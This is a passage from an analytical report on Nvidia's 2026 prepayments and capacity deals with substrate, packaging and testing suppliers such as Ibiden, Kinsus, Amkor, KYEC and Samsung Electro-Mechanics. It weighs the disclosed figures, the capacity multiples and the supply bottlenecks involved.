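The prepayment is surprisingly large. At the exchange rate Chiang uses, about ¥158 to the dollar, Ibiden's ¥280 billion for Ono is roughly $1.8 billion. If "multibillion" means at least $2 billion, Nvidia's prepayment exceeds the plant's entire February budget. The sum may reflect the value of the substrates Nvidia is reserving, which could be much larger than the cost of the machines that make them. Nvidia may also be paying in instalments over several years. Without the contract, it isn't possible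 to say what share of the construction cost Nvidia is covering.

It is also unclear what "three times current capacity" means, because the Ono plant was still being brought up to its planned capacity. Ibiden's president, Koji Kawashima, said in a December 2024 interview that the company was discussing when to bring the second half of Ono's capacity into use. The plan then was to open at 25% of capacity around the end of 2025 and reach 50% by March 2026, according to Taipei Times. If Ono was at 50% when Nvidia made its announcement, tripling it would mean 150% of the originally planned capacity, which would take more productive lines or more floor space. If it was still at 25%, tripling it would reach 75% of the original plan.

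The Ibiden multiple applies to the entire plant, while the Kinsus multiple applies to capacity dedicated to Nvidia. Ibiden also supplies Intel and AMD, and Nvidia's share of the additional output is not public.

Ibiden's recent results and expansion plans help explain why it might want customers' money even in a boom. On 29 October it raised its revenue forecast for the year to March 2027 to ¥565 billion, 36% more than the year before, according to Chiang. That is still 9% below the ¥620 billion it had once hoped to reach in the previous year. On 30 November, Ibiden signed a preliminary agreement to acquire land for four more factory buildings in Ono. Kawashima put the cost at about ¥500 billion per building, with operations to begin in 2030 or later, 박 reports. Together, the four buildings would cost more than three times the company's forecast revenue for the current year.

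### Unimicron's KF expansion

Nvidia has a capacity reservation agreement with Unimicron that supports an expansion in Taiwan called KF. The new lines should begin production in the second quarter of 2027 and reach full output in mid-2028, according to DoNews, which gives no financial figures and does not say how much substrate capacity they will add.

The schedule suggests that Unimicron had started the expansion before the announcement. Unimicron expects KF's first output within about eight months, whereas Ibiden needed almost three years at Ono, so Unimicron probably has a building ready or nearly ready. Nvidia may therefore have secured a claim on a project that Unimicron would have carried out anyway, though the agreement may have made the project larger or faster.

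New ABF lines start with low yields, so allowing about a year between first and full output is realistic. Unimicron's early output should still help Nvidia before Ono's new lines start, if KF passes qualification on time.

### Packaging, testing and optical engines

Amkor is expanding advanced packaging in South Korea and will use a new factory there for part of the expansion. It aims to more than quadruple its capacity for interposer wafers, the silicon discs from which interposers are cut, by the end of 2028, according to DoNews. The target for substrates is a 2.5-times increase. Nvidia also relies on TSMC's CoWoS packaging for Vera Rubin, as Nvidia confirmed in November, so its total supply could grow much less than Amkor's capacity.

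The October agreement was Nvidia's second with Amkor in three months. On 23 July the two companies announced a multi-year agreement worth $1.5 billion for packaging and testing capacity in the United States, and Amkor's shares rose 17% in after-hours trading, according to Reuters' *Nvidia, Amkor strike $1.5 billion chip packaging deal*. Under the July agreement, Nvidia will prepay for capacity in Arizona and the companies will jointly develop new packaging methods, according to Amkor's announcement, published by 3D InCites. The announcement does not specify how much of the $1.5 billion Nvidia will prepay. Nvidia receives no shares in return, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*.

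DoNews does not give a figure for the Korean expansion. If the unconfirmed total of nearly $3 billion for the July and October agreements is correct, the October agreement is worth slightly less than $1.5 billion.

Nvidia's testing agreement with KYEC has the clearest financial terms. Nvidia is paying KYEC $1.1 billion in advance to reserve capacity, and KYEC will use the money to build and equip a test facility in the United States, with volume production due in April 2027. Each chip must be tested to check that it works before it can go to a customer. Nvidia expects its total testing capacity to double between 2026 and 2027, with capacity also added in Taiwan and Singapore. The Singapore expansion should reach volume production in February 2027.

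SPIL's part of the October programme concerns optical engines, small devices that convert electrical signals into light so that data can travel through glass fibre. In co-packaged optics, these engines sit in the same package as a switch chip. The electrical signals then travel a much shorter distance, which saves power. SPIL aims to raise its capacity for them fifteenfold by mid-2027 and to double that by the end of 2028, for a total of about 30 times the current level. Such a large multiple suggests that the present base is small, as one would expect for a product that has only begun to replace separate optical modules. (SPIL's November agreement covers advanced packaging.)

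The next table summarises the October programme and adds Amkor's July agreement. "Not disclosed" means the published accounts of these announcements give no figure.

| Supplier | Stage | Stated funding | Capacity target | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden | Substrates | Multibillion-dollar prepayment; exact sum not disclosed | 3 times Ono's current capacity | Ramp from Q1 2028; full output not disclosed |
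| Unimicron | Substrates | Capacity reservation; sum not disclosed | Not disclosed | First output Q2 2027; full output mid-2028 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Substrates | Not disclosed | A significant share of its yearly substrate output for Nvidia | By 2028 |
| Amkor, South Korea | Advanced packaging | Not disclosed | Interposer wafer capacity up by more than 300% | End of 2028 |
| Amkor, United States (July) | Advanced packaging and testing | $1.5 billion agreement; size of prepayment not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
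| KYEC | Testing | $1.1 billion prepayment | Not disclosed for the US facility | April 2027 |
| SPIL | Optical engines | Not disclosed | 15 times, then double that | Mid-2027, then end of 2028 |

### Why Nvidia funded several stages at once

An AI system needs all its parts, so the scarcest part limits how many systems Nvidia can ship. Suppose Nvidia can obtain substrates, packaging and testing for 100 accelerators a day. If it raises substrates to 250 and packaging to 200 but leaves testing at 100, it still ships 100 and has spent money on substrates and packaging it can't use. Raising testing to 200 as well would double shipments, though some substrates would still be left over.

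Shortages of advanced packaging have at times limited how many accelerators Nvidia could ship, even when enough silicon was available, according to The Next Web. Once packaging capacity grows, another component can become the bottleneck. At a March 2026 press briefing, Huang described watching the readiness of photonics (the technology behind optical engines), memory, packaging and manufacturing at the same time, according to Data Center Frontier's *Jensen Huang After the Keynote* (2026).

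The prepayments are also small compared with the revenue that a missing part can delay. Nvidia's second-quarter revenue was $96.2 billion, or about $1.06 billion a day, so the $1.1 billion for KYEC is roughly one day's revenue. A testing shortage that stopped all shipments for a week would delay about seven times as much. A real shortage would probably stop only some shipments, and most of the delayed revenue would arrive later. But Nvidia may also get much of its prepayment back as credit against test services it would have bought anyway.

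The targets are for testing to double by 2027 and substrates to reach 2.5 times their current level by 2029. If Nvidia added no more testing capacity after 2027, testing could become the tighter limit. But it has two more years to add some, and test facilities seem quicker to prepare than substrate plants. KYEC's new site is due to start volume production within six months of the announcement, while Ono's additional lines need more than a year to begin ramping up. It therefore makes sense for Nvidia to commit to the slowest stages first and adjust the faster ones later.

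The October programme did not include memory, although Kress had singled it out in August. Nvidia deals with memory makers separately. By July it had secured supply of HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, from South Korea's SK Hynix, according to The Next Web. But if memory remains the main bottleneck, meeting the substrate target will not be enough for Nvidia to ship 2.5 times as many accelerators.

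Competition gave Nvidia another reason to reserve capacity early. AMD was also investing in substrates, packaging and testing, and Wang (2026) argued in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* that chipmakers now compete for control of manufacturing resources as well as on product performance. A company that reserves capacity at only one stage of production can still lose out to competitors at the next. Uko (2026) reported in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that Nvidia had reserved capacity at nearly every stage of its accelerator supply chain by late October.

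Nvidia's choice of where to spend the money reflects more than a need for capacity. In July, Amkor presented the Arizona expansion as a way to strengthen American chip manufacturing and spread production across more countries. NVIDIA (2026) later described its work with suppliers on US production as a source of new manufacturing jobs. But the substrate expansions in the October programme are all in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, so chips packaged and tested in Arizona will probably still depend on substrates from Asia.

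## The 17 November announcement and the Kinsus agreement

Nvidia announced the Kinsus agreement on the same day as its results for the third quarter of fiscal 2027. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110%. In August the company had forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter.

Colette Kress led the earnings call as interim chief executive because Jensen Huang had resigned days before. "We've got this," Kress told investors, Hinchliffe reported in *Colette Kress on first Nvidia earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026). The board said on the call that it did not intend to bring Huang back and had begun looking for a successor, according to East Money's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). The board reinstated him on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

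Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which had been about 70%. Its fourth-quarter revenue forecast was above Wall Street's targets, according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026). Revenue for the first three quarters was about $294 billion. The $411 billion base that Martin used to estimate Nvidia's unmet demand now looks too low, since reaching it would take only $117 billion in the fourth quarter.

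### Which commitments were new

In its supply release, NVIDIA named six partners. It had new terms to announce with three of them.

| Partner | Work for Nvidia | What Nvidia announced on 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| Kinsus | Substrates | A new agreement, with a capacity multiple and dates |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Substrates | An amendment to an existing agreement |
| SPIL | Advanced packaging | A new expansion with multibillion-dollar Nvidia funding |
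| Amkor | Advanced packaging | The combined value of the July and October agreements |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing and packaging | No capacity figure |
| Foxconn | System assembly | No capacity figure |

The release's summary refers to "new agreements" with both substrate makers, but the body describes only the Kinsus agreement as new. Samsung Electro-Mechanics amended its existing contract to improve how its current factories operate. Nvidia gave no figure for the extra output, so the only substrate capacity it quantified that day is at Kinsus.

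For Amkor, NVIDIA confirmed that the July and October agreements total nearly $3 billion.

SPIL's agreement is separate from its October work on optical engines. Nvidia is providing billions of dollars for new advanced packaging lines in Taiwan, and these will increase the capacity SPIL dedicates to Nvidia by mid-2029. The lines will make interposer wafers, add solder bumps, and assemble and test packages. Nvidia did not say how much capacity they will add.

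Taiwanese media, including the broadcaster news site 三立新聞網 in *粉碎危機！輝達首度出面固樁 台積電、鴻海等6台廠齊發力*, saw the release partly as an effort to calm suppliers and investors after Huang's departure. The timing may well have served that purpose, but companies rarely negotiate multi-year factory expansions in a few days, so the talks with Kinsus and SPIL probably began while Huang was still in charge.

### The terms of the Kinsus agreement

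Kinsus plans to use its Youth campus in Taoyuan, northern Taiwan, to increase the ABF substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia "by more than 3.5x over current levels". Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the companies aim to have the additional capacity in the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia calls the agreement multi-year and says it builds on an existing supplier relationship. Scott Chen, Kinsus's chief executive, said the two companies had worked together for more than a decade.

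Nvidia did not disclose the price, the quantity it must buy, the length of the contract or the products the new lines will make. It also mentioned no payment to Kinsus, although the same release describes Nvidia's funding for SPIL and prepayments to Amkor.

The schedule suggests that Kinsus already has a building. It expects first output about 8 to 13 months after the announcement, compared with almost three years for Ibiden's Ono plant. The Youth campus is in an industrial park in Yangmei, the district where Kinsus was adding ABF capacity in 2021. A Yam News report, *輝達大簽長約擴產 台積電、矽品等台廠供應鏈受惠* (2026), also describes the work as an expansion of the Youth plant.

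It is less clear what Kinsus will have achieved by the third quarter of 2028. It may only have installed the machines, or the lines may also have passed Nvidia's qualification and reached their normal yield. The difference in output could be large, because yields on new ABF lines start low.

Any delay would come at a bad time for Nvidia. In July, *ABF 載板 2027-28 供不應求缺口擴大* (2026), by the Taiwanese broker KGI, forecast that ABF supply would fall 22% short of demand in 2027 and 29% short in 2028. The 2028 figure roughly follows from KGI's other forecasts. Demand growing by 39% a year, measured by area, would reach 2.7 times its 2025 level by 2028, while capacity would reach only 1.86 times. If the market was balanced in 2025, supply in 2028 would be about 31% short.

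Nvidia also did not say how the Kinsus agreement relates to its October target of 2.5 times the current substrate capacity. Kinsus was not among the October suppliers, so its new lines may add capacity beyond the target. But Nvidia may already have been counting on Kinsus when it set the target, in which case the new lines are part of the increase it had already announced.

### How much capacity "3.5x" could mean

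Suppose Kinsus can make 1,000 units of ABF substrate a month and dedicates 300 to Nvidia. This invented example shows how widely the possible readings differ.

| Reading | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's capacity rises to 3.5 times its current level | 300 | 1,050 | 750 |
| Nvidia's capacity rises by 3.5 times its current level | 300 | 1,350 | 1,050 |
| Kinsus's whole ABF capacity rises to 3.5 times its current level | 1,000 | 3,500 | 2,500 |

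Nvidia's usage supports the first reading. The November release calls the October target "an aggregate 2.5x increase", and fuller accounts of that target put the total at 2.5 times the current level, not 3.5 times. If Nvidia used "x" the same way for Kinsus, 300 units would become at least 1,050. The Yam News report also describes capacity growing to 3.5 times, all of it for Nvidia.

The third reading comes from 三立新聞網, which wrote that Kinsus's ABF capacity would grow by more than 3.5 times, without limiting the figure to Nvidia's share. That would require much more money than the public figures suggest. KGI expects the main ABF makers to invest $19.1 billion between 2025 and 2028 as capacity grows by 86%, or roughly $220 million for each 1% of the world's 2025 capacity added. If Kinsus still has about 6% of the market, as it did in 2021, raising its whole ABF capacity to 3.5 times the current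 level would add the equivalent of 15% of world capacity and cost about $3.3 billion.

Kinsus approved about $744 million of spending on ABF equipment in February, and press reports put Nvidia's contribution at a little over $1 billion. Together these come to about $1.7 billion, or about half the required sum. The first reading is more consistent with this total, because $1.7 billion would be enough to raise Nvidia's capacity to 3.5 times its current level if Nvidia now uses about half of Kinsus's ABF lines, and more than enough if it uses less. This is a rough check, since Kinsus's market share may have changed and the company announced further spending in August.

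Nvidia said the expansion will come "from its Youth campus", but Kinsus has several plants, so it is also unclear whether the multiple applies to all the capacity dedicated to Nvidia or only to the part at Youth. If 100 of Nvidia's 300 units come from Youth today and the multiple applies only there, Youth would go to 350 units and the other plants would stay at 200, for a total of 550, or 1.8 times the current level. The more natural reading is that the multiple applies to all the dedicated capacity and that the growth happens at Youth, but the wording allows both.

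Kinsus could also supply some of the increase by reassigning lines that serve other customers. On the first reading, Nvidia gains 750 units. If Kinsus builds new lines for all of them, its total capacity rises from 1,000 to 1,750 and other customers keep their 700. If it builds only 500 and reassigns 250, Nvidia still gains 750, but total capacity rises only to 1,500 and the other customers' share falls to 450. Nvidia's references to "additional" capacity suggest that Kinsus will build most of it, but they don't rule out some reassignment, particularly before the new lines are ready.

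### Kinsus before the agreement

Kinsus is the substrate arm of Pegatron, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer that also builds Nvidia systems and is chaired by T.H. Tung. Kinsus was founded in September 2000 and listed on the Taiwan Stock Exchange in 2004, according to an investor presentation by Kinsus (2026). It has four numbered substrate plants in Taiwan and another site in Suzhou, China. It employs 6,000 people, according to a recruitment notice, 景碩科技's *115年度徵才活動* (2026).

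Besides ABF substrates, Kinsus makes substrates from BT (bismaleimide triazine), a stiffer resin used for phone chips, radio modules and memory. Its group accounts also include PegaVision, which makes contact lenses. Group revenue in 2025 was about NT$39.4 billion ($1.2 billion), slightly less than half of Ibiden's in its latest full financial year. Unimicron and Ibiden together have about 52% of the world's ABF capacity, according to KGI.

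The last glut hurt Kinsus even more than Ibiden. The annual revenue figures below are sums of monthly figures published by the stock exchange (TWSE, 2026), which is also the source for the earnings per share.

| Year | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Earnings per share (NT$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 42.4 | 15.47 |
| 2023 | 26.8 | 0.11 |
| 2024 | 30.5 | 0.11 |
| 2025 | 39.4 | 3.51 |

Kinsus's revenue fell by 37% in 2023 and its earnings per share by more than 99%. By 2025 revenue had nearly recovered, but earnings per share were still less than a quarter of their 2022 level. Kinsus therefore has good reason to want a customer's money before it multiplies its capacity.

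Kinsus was also slow to foresee a new shortage. In August 2025 it said supply of both ABF and BT substrates still exceeded demand, and it expected only high-end ABF to become tight by 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Kinsus*. By November, Tung was describing emergency expansion plans to meet a surge of AI server orders. In February 2026 Kinsus approved NT$23.5 billion for ABF equipment over three years, according to DIGITIMES's *Kinsus approves US$744M ABF expansion on clear three-year demand outlook*. That is about 60% of its 2025 revenue.

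Kinsus may also have raised money from shareholders. Its share capital rose 15%, from NT$4.57 billion in the February presentation to NT$5.27 billion on the stock exchange's sheet in June.

Sales recovered in 2026, with revenue from January to May 29% higher than a year earlier. Third-quarter profit rose 603% to NT$4.64 a share, according to 三立新聞網's *通吃輝達Vera CPU大單！「這大廠」Q3獲利年增暴衝603% 目標價喊1000元*. That was more than Kinsus earned per share in all of 2025. 三立新聞網 reported in *ABF載板迎漲價潮！「這大廠」拿下輝達Vera Rubin供應鏈 目標價至900元* that revenue and profit both set records. Earnings per share were still below the NT$4.79 reached in the third quarter of 2022, when Kinsus had fewer shares.

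### What Kinsus makes for Nvidia

Analysts associate Kinsus mainly with Nvidia's central processors, not its accelerators. They estimate that it supplies about half of the substrates for Grace, the older processor, and expect it to supply 80% to 100% of those for Vera, according to 三立新聞網. Neither company has confirmed these shares.

If the estimates are right, processors alone could explain much of the planned expansion. Raising Kinsus's share of Nvidia's processor substrates from half to between 80% and 100% would alone multiply its output of them by 1.6 to 2. In August, Kress expected sales of data-centre processors to more than double in the following financial year. If sales doubled as well, Kinsus would make 3.2 to 4 times as many substrates, close to the multiple in the agreement.

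The match may be a coincidence. Vera began shipping in volume in the third quarter, so Kinsus's current capacity may already reflect part of its larger share. Sales are also not the same as units, and a Vera substrate may need more factory capacity than a Grace one. But the arithmetic is a reason not to assume 3.5 times the capacity at Kinsus means 3.5 times as many accelerators. A Rubin rack holds 36 central processors among its 144 large packages, so even a supplier of every Vera substrate would make only a quarter of the rack's large substrates.

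### The reported $1 billion from Nvidia

Taiwanese and Chinese media reported that Nvidia was putting more than $1 billion in cash into the Youth expansion. DoNews' *英伟达投资超10亿美元支持景硕扩产ABF基板* (2026), an automatically generated brief that cites no source, gave the figure on 18 November. It added that Nvidia planned to join later Kinsus expansions if the first was not enough, to secure supply until 2030. The next day, 三立新聞網's *黃仁勳去職後時代 輝達投10億仍跌停是它* gave the same sum and year.

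A better-sourced version followed on 25 November. *大和碩AI軍團3／景碩股價飆市值甩尾 童子賢揭輝達300億現金贊助內幕*, which 三立新聞網 republished from the magazine *Mirror Weekly*, put the money at NT$33 billion (about $1.04 billion at the exchange rate implied by the February announcement) and attributed the account to Tung. Tung chairs Kinsus's parent company and should know whether the money exists, so the payment is probably real, but Nvidia has not confirmed the sum.

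The reports disagree on what kind of payment it is, calling it an investment, an injection of funds or sponsorship. A capacity prepayment seems most likely, since Nvidia has used prepayments with Ibiden, KYEC and Amkor and did not mention buying shares in Kinsus. At Kinsus's share price in early June, NT$33 billion would have bought about 9% of the company, a stake that would normally require its own disclosure.

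The sum is very large for Kinsus, whatever form it takes. It is 1.4 times the equipment budget the company approved in February and more than ten times its 2025 pre-tax profit. Kinsus could hardly have paid for an expansion of this size from its own earnings.

Nvidia's head of operations, Debora Shoquist, looks for suppliers with technical skill, willingness to try something new and enough financial strength to invest in Nvidia's production ramps, according to NVIDIA's *How the World's Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026), an interview published the day before the announcement. If a supplier has only two of the three, Shoquist said, sometimes "you have to invest in the company to make them a partner". Shoquist's examples were makers of optical components, but Kinsus also fits the description because it has worked with Nvidia for years and earned almost nothing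 in 2023 and 2024.

### How investors reacted

On 19 November Kinsus's shares fell by Taiwan's 10% daily limit, and Unimicron and Nan Ya PCB also dropped sharply. 三立新聞網 attributed the falls to a weak market, high valuations and doubts about when Nvidia's new AI platform would ship. On 5 June, months before the agreement, Kinsus's shares had closed at NT$712, about 200 times earnings by TWSE's calculation, so investors were already paying for rapid growth.

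Analysts remained optimistic. 三立新聞網 reported one forecast that Kinsus will earn NT$40.7 a share in 2027, more than twice its record third-quarter earnings at an annual rate, with a target price of NT$1,000. The lines for Nvidia will not start production until the second half of that year, and their early yields will probably be low. Most of the forecast increase must therefore come from higher prices, more valuable products and lines Kinsus was already adding before it signed with Nvidia.

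## The Samsung Electro-Mechanics agreement and its November amendment

Nvidia's other substrate deal in November amended a four-week-old contract with Samsung Electro-Mechanics, the Samsung group's maker of electronic components. Samsung Electro-Mechanics had announced the partnership on 21 October, as part of the programme with six suppliers. The two companies describe the amendment differently, and neither is the source of the most widely repeated figure for Nvidia's payment.

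### The October agreement

The companies agreed to invest jointly in ABF substrate lines reserved for Nvidia at two South Korean factories, in Sejong and Busan. The multi-year agreement covers substrates for Nvidia's compute chipsets and for the switches that carry data between chips in a data centre. Deliveries were due to start in 2026. Evertiq noted that neither company had said how much it was investing or how they would split the cost.

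The core of the deal is new production lines exclusively for Nvidia, according to 김's *삼성전기, 엔비디아 전용 AI 반도체 기판 생산라인 구축…전략적 파트너십 체결* (2026). DoNews also reported Nvidia's announcement that Samsung Electro-Mechanics will supply it immediately from existing Korean lines while the two companies upgrade both sites and build new plants there. The companies announced the deal with only ten weeks left in 2026, which is very little time to qualify a new product, so Nvidia had probably already approved some of these substrates.

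The existing lines had little spare capacity. In the first half of 2026 Samsung Electro-Mechanics made 325,000 square metres of package substrates, 89% of its capacity of 366,000, according to 권's *엔비디아, 삼성전기 기판에 공동투자…LG이노텍과 '로봇 눈' 개발* (2026). The rate in 2025 was 70%. Brokers estimated that utilisation of the FC-BGA lines alone was in the low 90s, in percent, by the second quarter. A large immediate supply for Nvidia would therefore have to come partly from better yields or from capacity now serving other customers.

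Measured by area, the company has hardly grown since the last shortage. Doubling the half-year figure gives a capacity of 732,000 square metres a year, 4% more than the 703,000 it reported making in 2021. The two figures may not cover the same products, but they suggest that the company had no large block of idle production lines for Nvidia to take over.

Samsung Electro-Mechanics expects its volume for Nvidia to grow at a double-digit annual rate and to take up a "significant portion" of its total yearly package substrate capacity by 2028. Both phrases are vague. Double-digit growth could mean anything from 10% to 99% a year, which would multiply the volume by between 1.2 and 4 over two years. If Nvidia used 10% of the company's capacity in 2026 and the total stayed the same, growth of 10% a year would bring its share to only 12% in 2028, and reaching 20% would take growth of 41% a year.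 So either the company expects growth well above 10%, or Nvidia's share is already substantial.

The total also includes substrates other than ABF, such as those for memory chips. If half of the total capacity were for ABF, a customer using 20% of the total, all of it for ABF, would be using 40% of the ABF capacity.

### How Samsung Electro-Mechanics became a supplier

According to 권, Samsung Electro-Mechanics first appeared as an official supplier of package substrates to Nvidia in October. The business seems to have begun unofficially before then. In February, DIGITIMES's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics poised to enter Nvidia NVSwitch substrate supply chain* relayed a South Korean newspaper's report that the company had won its first role with Nvidia, which was to make FC-BGA substrates for NVSwitch, the chip that connects the accelerators in a rack. 권 adds that the industry also understood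 that the company was supplying substrates for Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit), a processor for running language models.

A switch chip is a sensible place for a new supplier to start. Its package has no HBM stacks, so the chips lost to a bad substrate cost less than those in an accelerator. The supplier can show that its yields are stable before it takes on larger packages.

Samsung Electro-Mechanics says that in October 2022 it became the first company in South Korea to mass-produce FC-BGA substrates for servers. It therefore had about four years of experience with server substrates when Nvidia named it as a supplier. It had also won AMD as a data-centre customer, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Samsung Electro Mechanics collaborates with AMD*.

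The company told Evertiq that the technical barriers in this market are exceptionally high. Very fine wiring reduces signal loss, which matters especially in a network switch because fast signals weaken as they travel along the wire. Warpage and flatness determine the yield and how long the package lasts. A substrate can pass its electrical tests and still fail later if repeated heating and cooling bends it enough to crack a solder joint. The substrate must also suppress electrical noise in the power supply.

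Nvidia would put money directly into the Korean plants and receive a long-term supply of substrates in return, according to 이데일리's *삼성전기, 엔비디아와 AI 반도체 기판 동맹 강화…세종·부산에 전용 공장* (2026). The Korean broker iM Securities, quoted by 권, took Nvidia's support to mean that demand is visible until 2028 and that Nvidia is seriously worried about a shortage. The worry about a shortage is convincing, but the 2028 horizon may be too cautious. The new lines at Sejong will not begin mass production until September 2028, and Nvidia would have little reason to help pay for them unless it expected to need substrates well beyond that year.

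Samsung Electro-Mechanics also wanted long-term contracts, which it says make it less exposed to business cycles, and had been signing them for several products. The latest, for memory substrates, was worth 360.5 billion won (about $260 million), with shipments starting in 2027. *Samsung Electro-Mechanics extends long-term contracts to memory substrates, totaling KRW4.3T* (Tsai, 2026) put the total value of these contracts at 4.3 trillion won, including those for capacitors. The article appeared several hours before the Nvidia announcement, so the total probably excludes that agreement.

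### Two accounts of the November amendment

Nvidia gave the amendment two sentences and a quotation from Samsung Electro-Mechanics' chief executive, Chang Duck-hyun. Samsung Electro-Mechanics published a longer statement on 18 November, Korean time. The table compares Nvidia's release with Samsung Electro-Mechanics' account, as reported by Nam and in Evertiq's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Nvidia strengthen collaboration on AI infrastructure* (2026).

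| Subject | Nvidia's account | Samsung Electro-Mechanics' account |
|---|---|---|
| Existing factories | Better operations, to support higher production of Nvidia's products | More efficient lines, high quality standards and flexible production |
| Substrates | An amended supply agreement; no products or quantities | More substrates for next-generation GPUs; no quantities |
| MLCCs | Only in the quotation from Chang | Part of the expanded collaboration |
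| Further Nvidia funding | Not mentioned | Under review, for both sites |
| Timing | No date | Full-scale mass production from 2029 |

The accounts agree about the existing factories. Improvements there could help Nvidia soonest, because Samsung Electro-Mechanics could raise yields on its current lines long before it finishes a new building.

The other differences may partly reflect what each company chose to publish. Nvidia described what the two sides had already agreed, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics added what it hopes will follow. The clearest example is the additional funding, which Nvidia was still only considering in November. According to Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Nvidia had agreed in October to provide "large-scale funding" for dedicated plants at Sejong and Busan.

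The 2029 date may depend on that review. The extra money would pay for production facilities and advanced equipment, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics would build its full-scale production system on that basis, according to 권's *삼성전기·엔비디아, GPU용 기판 협력 확대…추가 자금 지원 검토* (2026). If Nvidia does not provide the money, full-scale production could be smaller or start later. But the date also fits the schedule of the lines already planned for Sejong, which are due to start mass production in September 2028, because a new ABF line can take about a year to reach full output. To count towards Nvidia's three-year substrate target, these lines must contribute by about October 2029.

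The November statement names next-generation GPUs, whose substrates are among the hardest to make. This could be a step forward for the supplier, because the October agreement referred to "compute chipsets", a term that can include central processors and other chips as well as accelerators. However, the company spoke of continuing to expand this supply, so the October contract may already have included some GPU substrates.

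It is less certain that Nvidia has made a firm commitment to buy capacitors. Nam describes MLCCs as part of the supply agreement, while Samsung Electro-Mechanics, in a statement reported by Evertiq, says the two companies are "expanding the scope of their collaboration" to include them. Nvidia calls the amended contract a substrate supply agreement, and its operations chief, Debora Shoquist, mentions only the substrate partnership when quoted in the Samsung Electro-Mechanics statement. The companies may have a capacitor contract with fixed volumes, or may only have agreed to work towards one.

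### Why substrates and capacitors belong together

A capacitor steadies a processor's voltage better when it is closer to the processor. Every conductor opposes sudden changes in current, a property called inductance. Longer paths generally have more inductance. The resulting voltage drop equals the inductance multiplied by the rate at which the current changes.

Suppose an accelerator's current jumps by 100 amperes in 10 nanoseconds. The voltage drops by 0.1 volts across a path with an inductance of 10 picohenries, which is a tenth of a one-volt supply. If a closer capacitor reduces the inductance to 2 picohenries, the drop is 0.02 volts.

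The capacitors must also hold enough charge to last until a slower part of the power supply responds. Supplying 100 amperes for 100 nanoseconds, with a voltage drop of no more than 0.05 volts, takes 200 microfarads, or 200 capacitors of one microfarad each. These are illustrative round numbers, but they show why a processor that draws about two thousand amperes needs so many small capacitors.

Embedding capacitors in the substrate shortens their path to the chip by placing them almost directly under it, and leaves more of the surface free for other connections. Samsung Electro-Mechanics can embed MLCCs as well as silicon capacitors, which are made with chipmaking methods. According to 권, the company says it will use this technology in the data-centre substrates it supplies to Nvidia.

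However, a faulty capacitor can ruin the whole substrate, as can any other fault in an inner layer. If a substrate contains 100 capacitors and each has a 99.9% chance of surviving the process, all of them will survive in only about 90% of substrates. At 99.99% each, this rises to 99%. The capacitors must therefore tolerate the heat and pressure of every later lamination step.

A company that makes both parts can design them for each other. It can adjust the thickness of a capacitor to suit the layer around it, and test the capacitor in its own presses. When a package fails, the company's engineers can check data from both production lines, whereas two separate suppliers might each blame the other's part. This would help Nvidia if it wants to embed more capacitors in future packages.

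But most of a server's capacitors probably sit outside the processor's substrate, on circuit boards and in power equipment. For these, the benefit to Nvidia is mainly security of supply. Nam reports the company as saying that an AI server needs more than ten times as many MLCCs as a conventional server. At that ratio, if one server in ten were an AI server, AI servers would use more than half of all the MLCCs in servers.

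Samsung Electro-Mechanics has an estimated 40% of the market for MLCCs in AI servers, so its capacitors are probably already in many systems built around Nvidia's chips. A direct agreement could give Nvidia a stronger claim on them as other buyers reserve the same products. In June the company signed a 454 billion won ($294 million) MLCC contract with an unnamed American technology company, which runs for one year from January 2027, according to Nam's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics bags $294 mil. MLCC supply deal with US Big Tech* (2026). By early September it had signed another for $790 million and had long-term MLCC agreements with more than ten companies, according to Evertiq's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics signs $790M AI server MLCC contract* (2026). Some customers have also begun to commit money to expanding MLCC capacity.

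The arrangement also concentrates risk for Nvidia. If it relies on Samsung Electro-Mechanics for a large share of both parts, a strike or a quality problem there could hold up two components at once. Nvidia still buys substrates from Ibiden, Unimicron and Kinsus, but a substrate designed around one company's embedded capacitors would be harder to move to another supplier.

### The cost of the Sejong expansion

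On 28 September, before it announced the Nvidia partnership, Samsung Electro-Mechanics said in a regulatory filing that it would spend 4.27 trillion won ($3.14 billion) on FC-BGA capacity at Sejong, its largest ever investment in a single product. According to *Samsung Electro-Mechanics to invest $3.14 bil. for substrate plant in Sejong* (Nam, 2026), spending runs from September 2026 to May 2028, and mass production starts in September 2028. This leaves about four months after the investment period for any remaining tests and customer qualification.

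The company also plans to spend 2.51 trillion won on its FC-BGA plant in Vietnam, bringing the total to 6.78 trillion won, or about $5 billion. The Vietnamese expansion should be operating by June 2030, according to Evertiq's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics to invest $5 billion to meet FCBGA demand* (2026). The Nvidia agreement names only the Korean sites.

A different figure appeared the day after the partnership became public. Reuters' *Samsung Electro-Mechanics gets $2.8 billion chip investment from Tesla, Nvidia, report says* (2026) relayed a story from South Korea's *Maeil Business Newspaper*. Citing industry sources, the newspaper reported that Nvidia would put 2.6 trillion won and Tesla 1.1 trillion won into the Sejong lines, a total of 3.7 trillion won ($2.8 billion). Nvidia's part is about $2 billion at the exchange rate Reuters used.

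The two figures are compatible because $3.14 billion is the planned cost of the expansion and $2.8 billion is the amount customers would reportedly contribute. The articles use different exchange rates, about 1,360 won to the dollar in September and 1,322 in October. In won, the gap is 0.57 trillion. If both figures are right and concern the same lines, customers would provide 87% of the cost, including 61% from Nvidia.

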